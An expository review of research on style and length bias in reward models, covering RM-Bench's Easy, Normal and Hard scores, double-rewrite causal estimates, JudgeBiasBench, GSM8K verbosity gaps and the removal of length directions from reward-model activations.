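GPT-4o's answers are long and full of Markdown by default, and these originals serve as the most elaborate style. GPT-4o then stripped out the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which form nine pairs. Number the styles 1 for concise, 2 for detailed and 3 for detailed with Markdown. Write $A_{st}$ for the pairwise accuracy with the right answer in style $s$ and the wrong answer in style $t$. The benchmark averages the nine accuracies into three scores:

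$$\text{Easy} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}), \quad \text{Normal} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}), \quad \text{Hard} = \tfrac{1}{3}(A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23})$$

The matrix for chat looks like this, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Chat pairs | Wrong, concise (40) | Wrong, detailed (406) | Wrong, Markdown (489) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise (40) | Normal | Hard | Hard |
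| Right, detailed (351) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, Markdown (423) | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The paper illustrates the matrix with FsfairX, the Llama 3 reward model that did much worse on RewardBench when the better answer was shorter. On chat, FsfairX prefers the right answer an average of 93.3% of the time in the three Easy cells, where that answer has the more elaborate style. The average falls to 72.1% in the Normal cells, where the styles match, and to 18.6% in the Hard cells, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. All three figures come from the same six answers to each prompt, and only the pairing of styles changes.

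A reward model that always scored the more elaborate answer higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. One whose scores didn't depend on style would have about the same accuracy on all three. If accuracy is much higher on Hard than on Easy, the reward model scores plain answers higher, which is the pattern overcorrection would produce on this test.

The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.18 lead gives the longer false sentence only a 54% chance of beating the correct one, but best-of-N selection would always choose it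 over the correct one. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In this case, though, the extra clause raised the score by 0.19, while the factual error lowered it by only 0.01.

### Scores in 2024 and since

The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. These are some of the results.

| RM-Bench accuracy, 2024 | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
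| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, helpful and harmless dialogues | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, and its Hard score of 46.6% became the paper's headline result because it is below chance. That score is an average across four domains. The model scored 33.9% on chat, 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, which implies about 93% on safety, where a refusal is easy to tell apart from instructions for robbing a bank, whatever the style.

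The four Tülu models come closest to a controlled experiment, since they belong to one series and were each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different source. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes scores answers almost entirely on style. It is barely better than chance when styles match, and its accuracy is more than 70 points lower when the wrong answer has the elaborate style than when the right answer does. SOLAR tends to favor plainer answers and is most accurate when the right answer is the plainer one.

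Newer scores need careful comparison because papers average them differently. *RM-Bench* gives its four subject areas equal weight, while *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) averages over all pairs, a third of which concern safety. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the newer Skywork series, scores 60.0% on Hard when averaged over all pairs and 54.9% with equal weights. The equal-weight score is about eight points higher than that of the older and much larger Skywork model. The gain comes from code (55.3%) and mathematics (49.0%). On chat it scores 31.5%, slightly less than the older model. Larger models in the newer series, which go up to 8 billion parameters, may well score higher, since Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) describe the series in *Patterning in Practice* as the state of the art for robustness on RM-Bench.

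Shinoda and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM gets 92.8% on Easy and 52.4% on Hard. (They probably average over pairs too, since they report 49.8% for FsfairX on Hard and the original paper reports 43.3%.) The drop is surprising because splitting RewardBench by length had revealed no length bias in INF-ORM or in the 2-billion-parameter GRM, whose accuracy falls from 86.7% on Easy to 45.7% on Hard. Either that split missed a real dependence on style, or the Hard pairs are unfair.

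In the 2024 results, a GRM built on Gemma 2B scored 84.9% on Easy mathematics pairs and 20.0% on Hard ones. A preference for elaborate solutions could therefore explain why GRM's choices on GSM8K got worse as the number of candidates grew.

### The link to trained policies

*RM-Bench* provides less evidence than its abstract suggests for a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of policies trained on the reward models. The evidence comes from the four Tülu reward models in the table and four policies trained on them using PPO with identical settings. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

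Those p-values are consistent with a calculation on twelve points, from four policies on three kinds of task. Twelve independent points would give a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.03 to 0.85, but these points are not independent because they come from only four reward models. The researchers also used the Hard score to predict mathematics and safety but the Normal score to predict code, because answers to coding questions tend to share a format. That may be sensible, but choosing the score by task could inflate the correlation.

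They also found that reward models with higher Hard scores on chat produced policies that depended less on style in Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat benchmark. This is the more relevant finding because the Hard score is meant to detect reliance on style, but it also rests on four policies. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation may not hold for other base models or training methods.

### Is the concise answer as good as the long one?

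On chat, a Hard score below 50% may partly reflect credit for accurate detail rather than a bias toward length. The Hard pairs compare a correct answer of about 40 tokens with wrong ones that average 406 or 489. The long answer contains an error, but it may also contain several hundred tokens of accurate explanation. In one example from the paper, the detailed answer about Schrödinger's cat includes who devised the thought experiment, when, and the fact that no real cat was involved, all of which the concise answer omits. A reader could reasonably give credit for such details too.

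Summarising an answer to a ninth of its length also changes its useful content. The Hard score on chat therefore mixes bias with legitimate credit for content, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone. This may be why the newer Skywork model improved on code and mathematics but not on chat.

The mathematics pairs are fairer because a wrong final answer is still wrong however much explanation comes with it. Concise correct solutions average 319 tokens, against 504 for detailed wrong ones. A remaining weakness is that the unit tests and answer checks come before the rewriting, so if a summary garbled a correct solution and no annotator noticed, it would still be labelled correct.

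In chat, even the same-style pairs differ in length. Detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, while those with Markdown average 489 and 423. A reward model that favours length will therefore lose points on Normal as well, and will look worse at spotting errors than it is. In mathematics, the lengths are within 1% of each other.

A more direct way to use the same six scores is to subtract the concise version's score from the detailed version's score for each answer. Both versions give the same answer, so differences between the right and wrong answers cannot affect the result. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate two kinds of training pairs. Some have similar content and different lengths, and would test for length bias. Others have different content and similar lengths, and would test whether the reward model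 responds to content.

All these designs depend on the rewriter, and a language model asked to change an answer's length will usually change other things too.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a clever way to deal with imperfect rewrites. They ask how much the reward would change if a response gained some attribute $W$, such as being long, while everything else about it stayed the same. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect:

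$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ is the same response without it. Comparing the average reward of naturally long and naturally short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length. Comparing each response with a single rewrite is better, but GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies formatting without being asked when it rewrites, so the rewrite scores higher for reasons unrelated to length.

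Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be response $y$ rewritten so that the attribute has value $w$. For each response, the estimator takes the difference

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is long} \\[4pt] R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is short} \end{cases}$$

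and averages it over the dataset. The original response drops out. Both texts in the comparison have been through GPT-4o, so both have had their typos corrected, and the correction cancels.

In one of the paper's samples, the original answer to a question about solid-state drives was a list crammed into a single paragraph. ArmoRM, a reward model, gave it 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and the version it then shortened again scored 0.163. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.040, but the double-rewrite estimate is 0.010, because GPT-4o turned the paragraph into a proper list when lengthening it and kept the list when shortening it. Across the eight randomly chosen answers from this dataset whose scores appear in the appendix, the average effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight answers are far too few to estimate anything,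 but they show how much a rewriter's tidying can matter.

Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew the true effect. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel changed FsfairX's score. It shouldn't, but both the comparison of natural averages and the single rewrite indicated a penalty, which grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero. So did its estimate of the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, even as they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive.

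On real reward models, comparing the average scores of naturally long and short responses gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to correct FsfairX's biases had reduced its length bias less than it first appeared, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

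The length correlations reported in 2023 deserve even more suspicion than they have received, but the double rewrite can also mismeasure the effect of length because it relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the reward additively, without interacting with the attribute being tested. Correcting typos probably satisfies both assumptions. Lengthening an answer may not, because GPT-4o has to find something to add, whereas shortening only removes material. If the additions contain mistakes, these appear on only one side of the comparison and do not cancel, so a penalty for errors could mask a bonus for length. If the additions are useful, the estimate includes credit that the longer answer deserved. The method therefore measures the effect of all the changes GPT-4o makes when asked for a longer answer,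 which may include more than length.

RM-Bench has the kind of imbalance that worried Reber and colleagues. Its Markdown answers are originals, its plain answers were rewritten once, and its concise answers were rewritten twice. A useful check on the Hard scores would be to expand the concise answers again and compare the expanded versions with the concise ones.

### Putting the style on the wrong answer

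Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, extend the design to more style features. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers with human preference labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers to weaken a style feature in the preferred one and add it to the rejected one. The features include length, attractive formatting, confident tone and citation of authorities. For features other than length, the researchers kept only pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the preferred one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each rewritten pair, and they discarded pairs for which Gemini's verdict no longer matched the human label.

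Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\#\{\text{correct before and wrong after}\}}{\#\{\text{correct before}\}}$$

Considering only correct verdicts is useful because it separates a reward model that errs because of style from one that could never identify the better answer. The last column below counts changed verdicts across nine features, including statements of the writer's gender and race.

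| Reward model | Accuracy before | BSR, length | BSR, formatting | Correct to wrong, wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 288, 243 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 499, 230 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 552, 220 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 588, 161 |

The top and bottom models are equally accurate on the original pairs, but changing the length reverses more than twice as many of the bottom model's correct judgments, a difference that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. For six of the seven reward models in the study, changing the formatting reversed more judgments than changing the length did, so an audit that tests only length can miss the larger problem.

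The rate would not be zero even for an unbiased model, because any rewriting changes scores slightly and flips some close verdicts by chance. For Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, 288 verdicts went from correct to wrong, but 243 went from wrong to correct. The net loss is 45 out of 3,004 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, which chance could plausibly explain ($p = 0.056$). For the bottom model, the net loss is 14.2 points. The net loss separates the two models far more clearly than their overall rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

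Another concern is that the filter may have removed the sort of pair that the benchmark needs, in which added length misleads the judge. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed. Some of the others presumably failed because the rewriting had changed which answer was better, and the researchers intended the filter to remove those. But Gemini 2.5 Pro would also reject a pair if the added length had fooled it, and an outside reader can't tell the two kinds of rejection apart.

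JudgeBiasBench also has no counterpart to RM-Bench's Easy score, because it always applies the style to the wrong answer. A reward model that penalized long, well-formatted answers would therefore score very well. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model to resist these biases, and it scored 75.5% on the original pairs and 80.5% on the rewritten ones. A model unaffected by style should score about the same on both. The increase may mean the training overcorrected, although the filter could also have left an easier set of pairs.

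### Pairs that nobody rewrote

Using natural pairs in which style and preference already conflict avoids rewriting errors. Liu and colleagues found such pairs in votes from Chatbot Arena. They kept English, single-turn questions without code where one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the voter preferred the shorter one. Their Arena-StyleConflict set is a sample of 1,000 of these pairs. Five reward models averaged 32.8% on it, ranging from 20.3% for a Mistral 7B model to 50.7% for InternLM2-7B.

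These scores look very low, but they are hard to interpret because of how the pairs were selected. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs and voters pick the worse answer a quarter of the time. The shorter answer then wins 45% of the votes ($0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.25$), and a third of those wins are mistakes. On a test made only of those votes, a perfect judge would score 67%, lower than the 100% scored by a rule that always picks the shorter answer.

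Results on this set also differ from those on RM-Bench. The small Skywork V2 model had the highest Hard score of the five but the second-lowest score on this set, at 22.9%. It may recognise errors well but still score detailed answers higher when there is no clear error, or many of the votes for shorter answers may have been noise. Preference labels can't show which explanation is correct.

Shinoda and colleagues used natural pairs more cautiously, splitting RewardBench by five measures of format:

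- length in characters
- the number of blank lines between paragraphs
- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of Markdown bold markers
- the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt

Unlike Arena-StyleConflict, each split includes both pairs where the better answer has more of the feature and pairs where it has less. FsfairX was right in 90.8% of pairs where the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% where it had fewer. For paragraph breaks, the figures were 93.2% and 75.6%. Overlap with the prompt made little difference.

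Some of these groups are tiny. When the better answer had less bold text, every model and variant scored either 66.67% or 100%, as one would expect from about three pairs. The features also tend to occur together, since a longer answer has more room for paragraphs and exclamation marks. A gap on one feature may therefore be caused by another, and separating their effects requires rewrites that change one feature at a time.

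### Why the Hard score needs the Easy score beside it

RM-Bench's Hard score is not an adequate summary on its own, because an increase is not always progress. Shinoda and colleagues showed this by applying Huang and colleagues' length calibration, the fitted curve that can reverse a bias, to FsfairX.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
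| FsfairX after length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration raised the Hard score by 30 points but lowered the Easy score by almost as much. The model is now markedly worse when the right answer is the elaborate one, so calibration replaced its preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. The Hard score alone would suggest that the problem was solved, and the overall score would not have shown either bias.

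Wang and colleagues made this trade-off deliberately. They reweighted the training pairs of a Gemma 2 9B reward model by each pair's estimated effect on the RM-Bench losses, aiming for a worse result on Easy and a better one on Hard. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17 and Easy accuracy remained higher, so the model came to rely less on style. Accuracy on matched styles fell from 70.6% to 69.1%, so the model became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

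The overall score again barely changed, even though performance collapsed on safety prompts that should have been answered. The researchers traced this collapse to a small class of training pairs. Because they had used the RM-Bench losses to set the weights, RM-Bench was no longer an independent test of the result. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was not used to set the target, fell by 1.4 points.

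## Concise and verbose correct answers to school mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues built a simple test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by combining controlled rewriting with known answers. The test can detect a preference for short answers as easily as a preference for long ones.

### Three answers to each problem

Each problem comes with a concise correct answer, which averages 171 words, and an incorrect answer, which averages 184. A language model rewrote each concise correct answer into a third, verbose answer. It was instructed to add explanation, spell out every step and include more context, making the solution at least two to three times as long without changing the result. The verbose answers average 477 words.

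The reward model scores all three answers, which gives two accuracies and the gap between them:

$$A_{\text{concise}} = P\big[r(x,y_{\text{concise}}) > r(x,y_{\text{wrong}})\big], \qquad A_{\text{verbose}} = P\big[r(x,y_{\text{verbose}}) > r(x,y_{\text{wrong}})\big]$$

$$G = A_{\text{verbose}} - A_{\text{concise}}$$

The wrong answer is the same in both comparisons, so a reward model without a length bias should be right equally often in each, and $G$ should be near zero. $G$ is positive if verbosity makes the model more likely to prefer the correct answer, and negative if it makes the model less likely to do so.

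The gap between the two accuracies is also the minimum share of problems on which verbosity decides the outcome. If a reward model ranks the concise correct answer above the wrong one on 80% of problems, and the verbose correct answer above the wrong one on 60%, then on at least 20% of problems it ranks the wrong answer below the concise answer but above the verbose one.

Many readers would prefer the short version of a correct school solution, so a reward model is not necessarily flawed if it scores that version above the verbose one. If it also scores a short wrong answer above the verbose correct one, its preference for brevity is overriding correctness.

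### Opposite faults in old and new models

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models that appear in the 2026 re-test of length calibration.

| Correct answer scores above the wrong one | Concise | Verbose | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
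| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, is at chance when the correct answer is about as long as the wrong one, which suggests that it can't tell a right solution from a wrong one. It is the worst of the five at judging mathematics, yet it has the highest accuracy when the correct answer is verbose, so a test with only verbose correct answers would have ranked it first.

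All four newer models have the opposite fault. The Allen Institute's model does worst. On at least a quarter of the problems, it scored the wrong answer below the concise correct one but above the verbose correct one. Averaging the two columns would hide these opposite faults, because DeBERTa would get 66.6% and the Allen Institute's model 68.7%.

The gaps don't reliably show how heavily each model penalises verbosity, because accuracy changes only when the order of two scores reverses. A penalty of 1 would reverse the order if the correct answer led by 0.5, but not if it led by 3. The Allen Institute's model may have the largest gap because it penalises verbosity most, or because it gave correct answers the narrowest leads before any penalty.

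### What else could produce a negative gap

As in other tests that rely on rewriting, the verbose answers may differ from the concise ones in more than length. Mistakes in the extra 300 words would make the penalty look larger than it is, and any tidying by the rewriter would make it look smaller.

A fourth answer that is both wrong and verbose would help narrow down the possible causes. If lengthening a wrong answer lowered its score as much as lengthening a right one did, the natural explanation would be a penalty for length. If lengthening lowered the scores of only the right answers, the reward model might be worse at recognizing correct solutions when they are long.

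The three Skywork models probably learned the length penalty from their preference pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report training the series on 26 million curated pairs with only the Bradley-Terry objective, so the loss had no separate term penalising length. Fein and colleagues call the penalty overcorrection and describe the newer models as trained to avoid length bias, but that description may be misleading for these three.

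Mathematics pairs could easily teach a reward model to prefer shorter answers. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in only 6.5% of mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench. *R²PO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports a milder pattern in one model's solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, where the wrong solutions averaged 281 tokens and the right ones 212. A model tends to keep writing when its reasoning goes wrong, so greater length is real evidence of error.

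A reward model that has learned this clue will do well on ordinary solutions but go wrong on the GSM8K test, where the rewriter has lengthened a correct solution and the clue no longer holds. This error is still a length bias, since the longer solution is equally correct. But its cause is different from debiasing that went too far, and fixing it would require different training data rather than a weaker length correction.

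### Why the correlations have the opposite sign

All four newer reward models penalise verbosity on GSM8K, yet their scores on RewardBench 2 rise with length. The Spearman correlation between score and length is 0.267 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.369 for the Allen Institute's model, which has the largest verbosity penalty, and 0.296 and 0.465 for the other two. Someone who saw only these correlations would conclude that all four models favour long answers.

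One reason may be that these correlations are pooled over very different prompts. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from six kinds of task. Some prompts ask for a colour of the rainbow, which takes one word, while others ask about history or cricket and need several paragraphs. These differences could account for the positive correlation. Among answers to the same GSM8K problem, the Skywork Llama model's correlation is only 0.022.

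Longer answers on RewardBench 2 may also be better. The benchmark draws on 20 language models of very different ability, and a fuller answer to an open question will often deserve its higher score. *Foundational Autoraters* reports that in the original RewardBench the longer answer is preferred in 79.1% of ordinary chat pairs, but in only 6.5% of mathematics pairs. A perfect judge would therefore tend to favour longer answers in chat and shorter ones in mathematics. RewardBench 2 has a different mix of tasks, and its correct refusals, which are usually short, probably lower the correlation between length and score.

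A third possibility is that reward rises with length up to a point and then falls. The GSM8K test compares only two lengths, and 477 words is very long for a school problem. A reward model could score a full explanation higher than a bare one and still penalise padding.

RM-Bench gives this some support. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the Skywork Llama model is right in 97.0% of Easy pairs and 86.5% of Hard pairs. The figures are 91.9% and 70.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 90.3% and 54.8% for the smallest Qwen model. All three do better when the correct answer is the elaborate one, the reverse of the GSM8K result. But RM-Bench's elaborate answers are GPT-4o's normal responses and its short ones are summaries, whereas the GSM8K test starts with a complete solution and pads it. RM-Bench also covers chat, code and safety, so the subject may matter as much as how the long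 and short answers were produced.

Both measurements could be correct under any of these explanations. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients from a linear regression of reward on those features, over a particular collection of responses. They stress that the coefficients depend on both the model and the collection, so they can change when the responses do. A claim that a reward model "favours length" is therefore incomplete without a description of the responses used to measure it.

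### Removing length from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues also looked for a representation of length inside the reward models. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called activations, before it produces a score. The score is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's activations plus a constant, $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ the weights.

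The researchers averaged the activations for a set of long responses and for a set of short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference points from "short" to "long" in the space of activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

They call this direction a probe. To remove it, they subtract from each response's activations the part that lies along it:

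$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the subtraction is complete, and a smaller $\alpha$ leaves some of the direction in place. When the score is a weighted sum, the new score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w \cdot \hat v)(h \cdot \hat v)$$

The factor $h \cdot \hat v$ is the response's position along the length direction, and $w \cdot \hat v$ is the weight the score gives that position. Suppose a verbose answer sits at 3 and a concise one at 1, the weight is 0.4, and the original scores are 3.2 and 2.5. Full removal subtracts the product of position and weight, which is 1.2 for the verbose answer and 0.4 for the concise one. The new scores are 2.0 and 2.1, so the concise answer now scores slightly higher. If the weight were −0.4, the same operation would raise the verbose answer's score by 1.2 and the concise one's by 0.4. The procedure can therefore undo a bias in either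 direction without anyone specifying the sign in advance.

| Before and after removing the length direction | Gap on GSM8K, in points | Correlation with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2, +0.8 | 0.611, 0.067 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | −7.5, −5.5 | 0.267, 0.305 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8, −3.0 | 0.465, 0.496 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | −13.9, −3.1 | 0.296, 0.305 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0, −6.4 | 0.369, 0.441 |

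DeBERTa's gap closes because its accuracy on verbose answers falls from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise ones. Its earlier success came from length alone. The gap for the Allen Institute's model closes instead because its accuracy on verbose answers rises from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise answers barely changes.

This result also makes it less likely that the newer models scored the verbose answers lower because of mistakes the rewriter introduced. If they had, removing a length direction should not have restored so much of the lost accuracy. The argument isn't conclusive, because the researchers built the probe from GSM8K answers too, and the direction may include other habits of verbose writing. It also doesn't hold for the Skywork Llama model, whose accuracy on verbose answers rose by only 2.1 points, too little to rule out chance. Something other than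 this direction accounts for most of that model's gap.

If a bonus for length had produced the newer models' positive correlations, removing the length direction should have lowered them, as it did for DeBERTa. All four rose instead (last column of the table), although only the increase for the Allen Institute's model is statistically significant. The correlations more likely come from something associated with length on RewardBench 2, such as completeness or the mixture of prompts.

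Finding that a reward model represents length internally does little to show that it is biased toward length. In a further test, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long responses from short ones using only the reward model's activations. Its AUC was at least 0.996, nearly perfect separation, for the four newer models, but only 0.837 for DeBERTa, which had by far the strongest preference for length. A reward model is biased only if length affects its score, and it can represent length very precisely while giving it little weight.

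After the researchers removed one direction, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.509 and 0.655 for four of the models and to 0.770 for the smallest Skywork model. Most of the information the classifier used therefore lay along that direction, although the smallest Skywork model clearly encodes length in other directions too. Shinoda and colleagues more selectively suppressed individual neurons whose activity tracks length or another style feature. They had to edit less than 2% of the neurons, most of them in the early layers. Reward models seem to encode length early, well before the last layer uses it to compute a score.

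### How much harm the correlation was doing

Best-of-N selection shows whether this affects the answers a user would see. Fein and colleagues fitted the probe on 512 GSM8K questions and tested it on another 807, with 64 responses per question from a small Llama model. Removing the length direction cut the mean absolute within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

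Both averages depend heavily on DeBERTa, a reward model that few people would choose now. Its correlation fell from 0.297 to nearly zero, and its accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, or about 29 more questions. For the other four models, the mean absolute correlation was already only 0.020, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 percentage points, or one or two questions.

The correlation did no measurable harm to the newer models on this task, which is unsurprising because a correlation of 0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in reward. Even DeBERTa improved only modestly, and the improvement may not reflect better judgement. Wrong GSM8K solutions tend to be long, so a scorer that favours length will pick too many of them. Removing that preference from a model that cannot judge the mathematics may just make its choices closer to random.

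The 25-point gap could still be harmful despite this result. The GSM8K gap measures how a reward model treats correct answers padded to nearly three times the usual length. Such answers are probably rare among the 64 ordinary attempts at a school problem that one small model wrote for the selection test, so the penalty had little opportunity to affect selection. A policy that wrote much longer answers would trigger it far more often.

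The effects were larger and less uniform on open-ended prompts. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. After they removed the probe's direction, the newly selected answers won 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons with the original selections for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models. For the Allen Institute's model, the new selections won 46.2%, a statistically significant loss.

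The longest and shortest responses to an open-ended prompt probably differ in completeness too, so this probe may have removed some information about quality along with length. The Allen Institute's model also lost 1.9 points of accuracy on RewardBench 2 when the researchers applied the GSM8K probe. That loss was within the five points they had decided in advance to tolerate, but the two results together suggest that the length direction in this model contains some useful information.

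Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, and without correctness labels it can't be measured with certainty. Their direct evidence of a penalty for length comes from one dataset of school problems and one kind of artificial padding. It is unknown whether the same models penalise long, accurate answers to medical or legal questions.

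### Confident wording and familiar styles

The same paper describes a style fault that looks considerably worse than the length fault. Fein and colleagues added expressions of uncertainty to answers from four sets of multiple-choice questions, then compared correct but hedged answers with wrong answers stated directly. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the direct wrong answer received the higher score more often than the hedged correct one.

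The Skywork Llama model, which had the smallest length penalty among the newer models, scored the hedged correct answer higher on only 26.5% of GSM8K questions, whereas a verbose correct answer had outscored a wrong one 67.7% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the model scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time, even though hedging a wrong answer surely improves it.

It is reasonable for a reward model to penalize hedging when the direct answer is right, but not so heavily that it ranks direct wrong answers above hedged correct ones. Removing an uncertainty direction from the activations raised the hedged correct answer's win rate in all 20 combinations, leaving only three in which the direct wrong answer won more often.

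The strength of the removal matters, however. In a related test, the researchers measured the correlation between an answer's stated confidence and its correctness. For the Allen Institute's model, the correlation rose from 0.271 to 0.332 when they removed half of the confidence direction, but fell to 0.102 when they removed all of it. The direction evidently held useful information as well as bias, and finding the best setting required correctness labels.

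Reward models may also favour the writing style of particular language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model, compared with its typical probability under nine others. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. The Skywork Llama model's scores correlated at 0.25 with the style of Qwen2.5-7B and at −0.21 with that of the smaller Llama 2 chat model.

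These correlations have the same weakness as the early ones for length. Qwen2.5 is newer and stronger than Llama 2, so text that resembles its writing may simply be better, and the researchers had no correctness labels here to separate style from quality.

Malik and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing reward models. They had reward models built on different base models rank the same completions from eight language models. Reward models built on a given base model ranked the output of that model, or a close relative, somewhat higher than the other reward models did. Differences in quality can't explain this, because all the reward models ranked the same text. The preference is slight, but it means a reward model may overrate a policy from the same family.

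A probe of this kind can find only biases that researchers already suspect, because they must first collect examples with and without the feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a wider search, in which an AI system proposes features that a reward model might wrongly favour and the method then tests whether it does. The researchers planted artificial biases to check how much the search misses.

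## Whether test scores predict the model that training produces

Developers test reward models for length bias because they expect a policy to pick up the reward model's mistakes in training. A test on fixed responses is therefore useful only if it predicts what kind of answers the reward model will later select or train a policy to write. Several studies have compared reward models' scores on offline tests with their results in use, and found that the scores predict the results of best-of-N selection fairly well and those of reinforcement learning much less well.

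### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict later performance. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so they don't overlap with the public benchmarks that developers use to judge policies. The overall score is a plain average over six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties".

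None of the six domains isolates style, but the ties domain comes close. Its questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. The same criterion would work for short and long versions of the same correct answer.

RewardBench 2 tested whether scores on its benchmark predict best-of-N results. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven public benchmarks of mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning, instruction-following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The Pearson correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the average quality of the responses they picked was 0.87.

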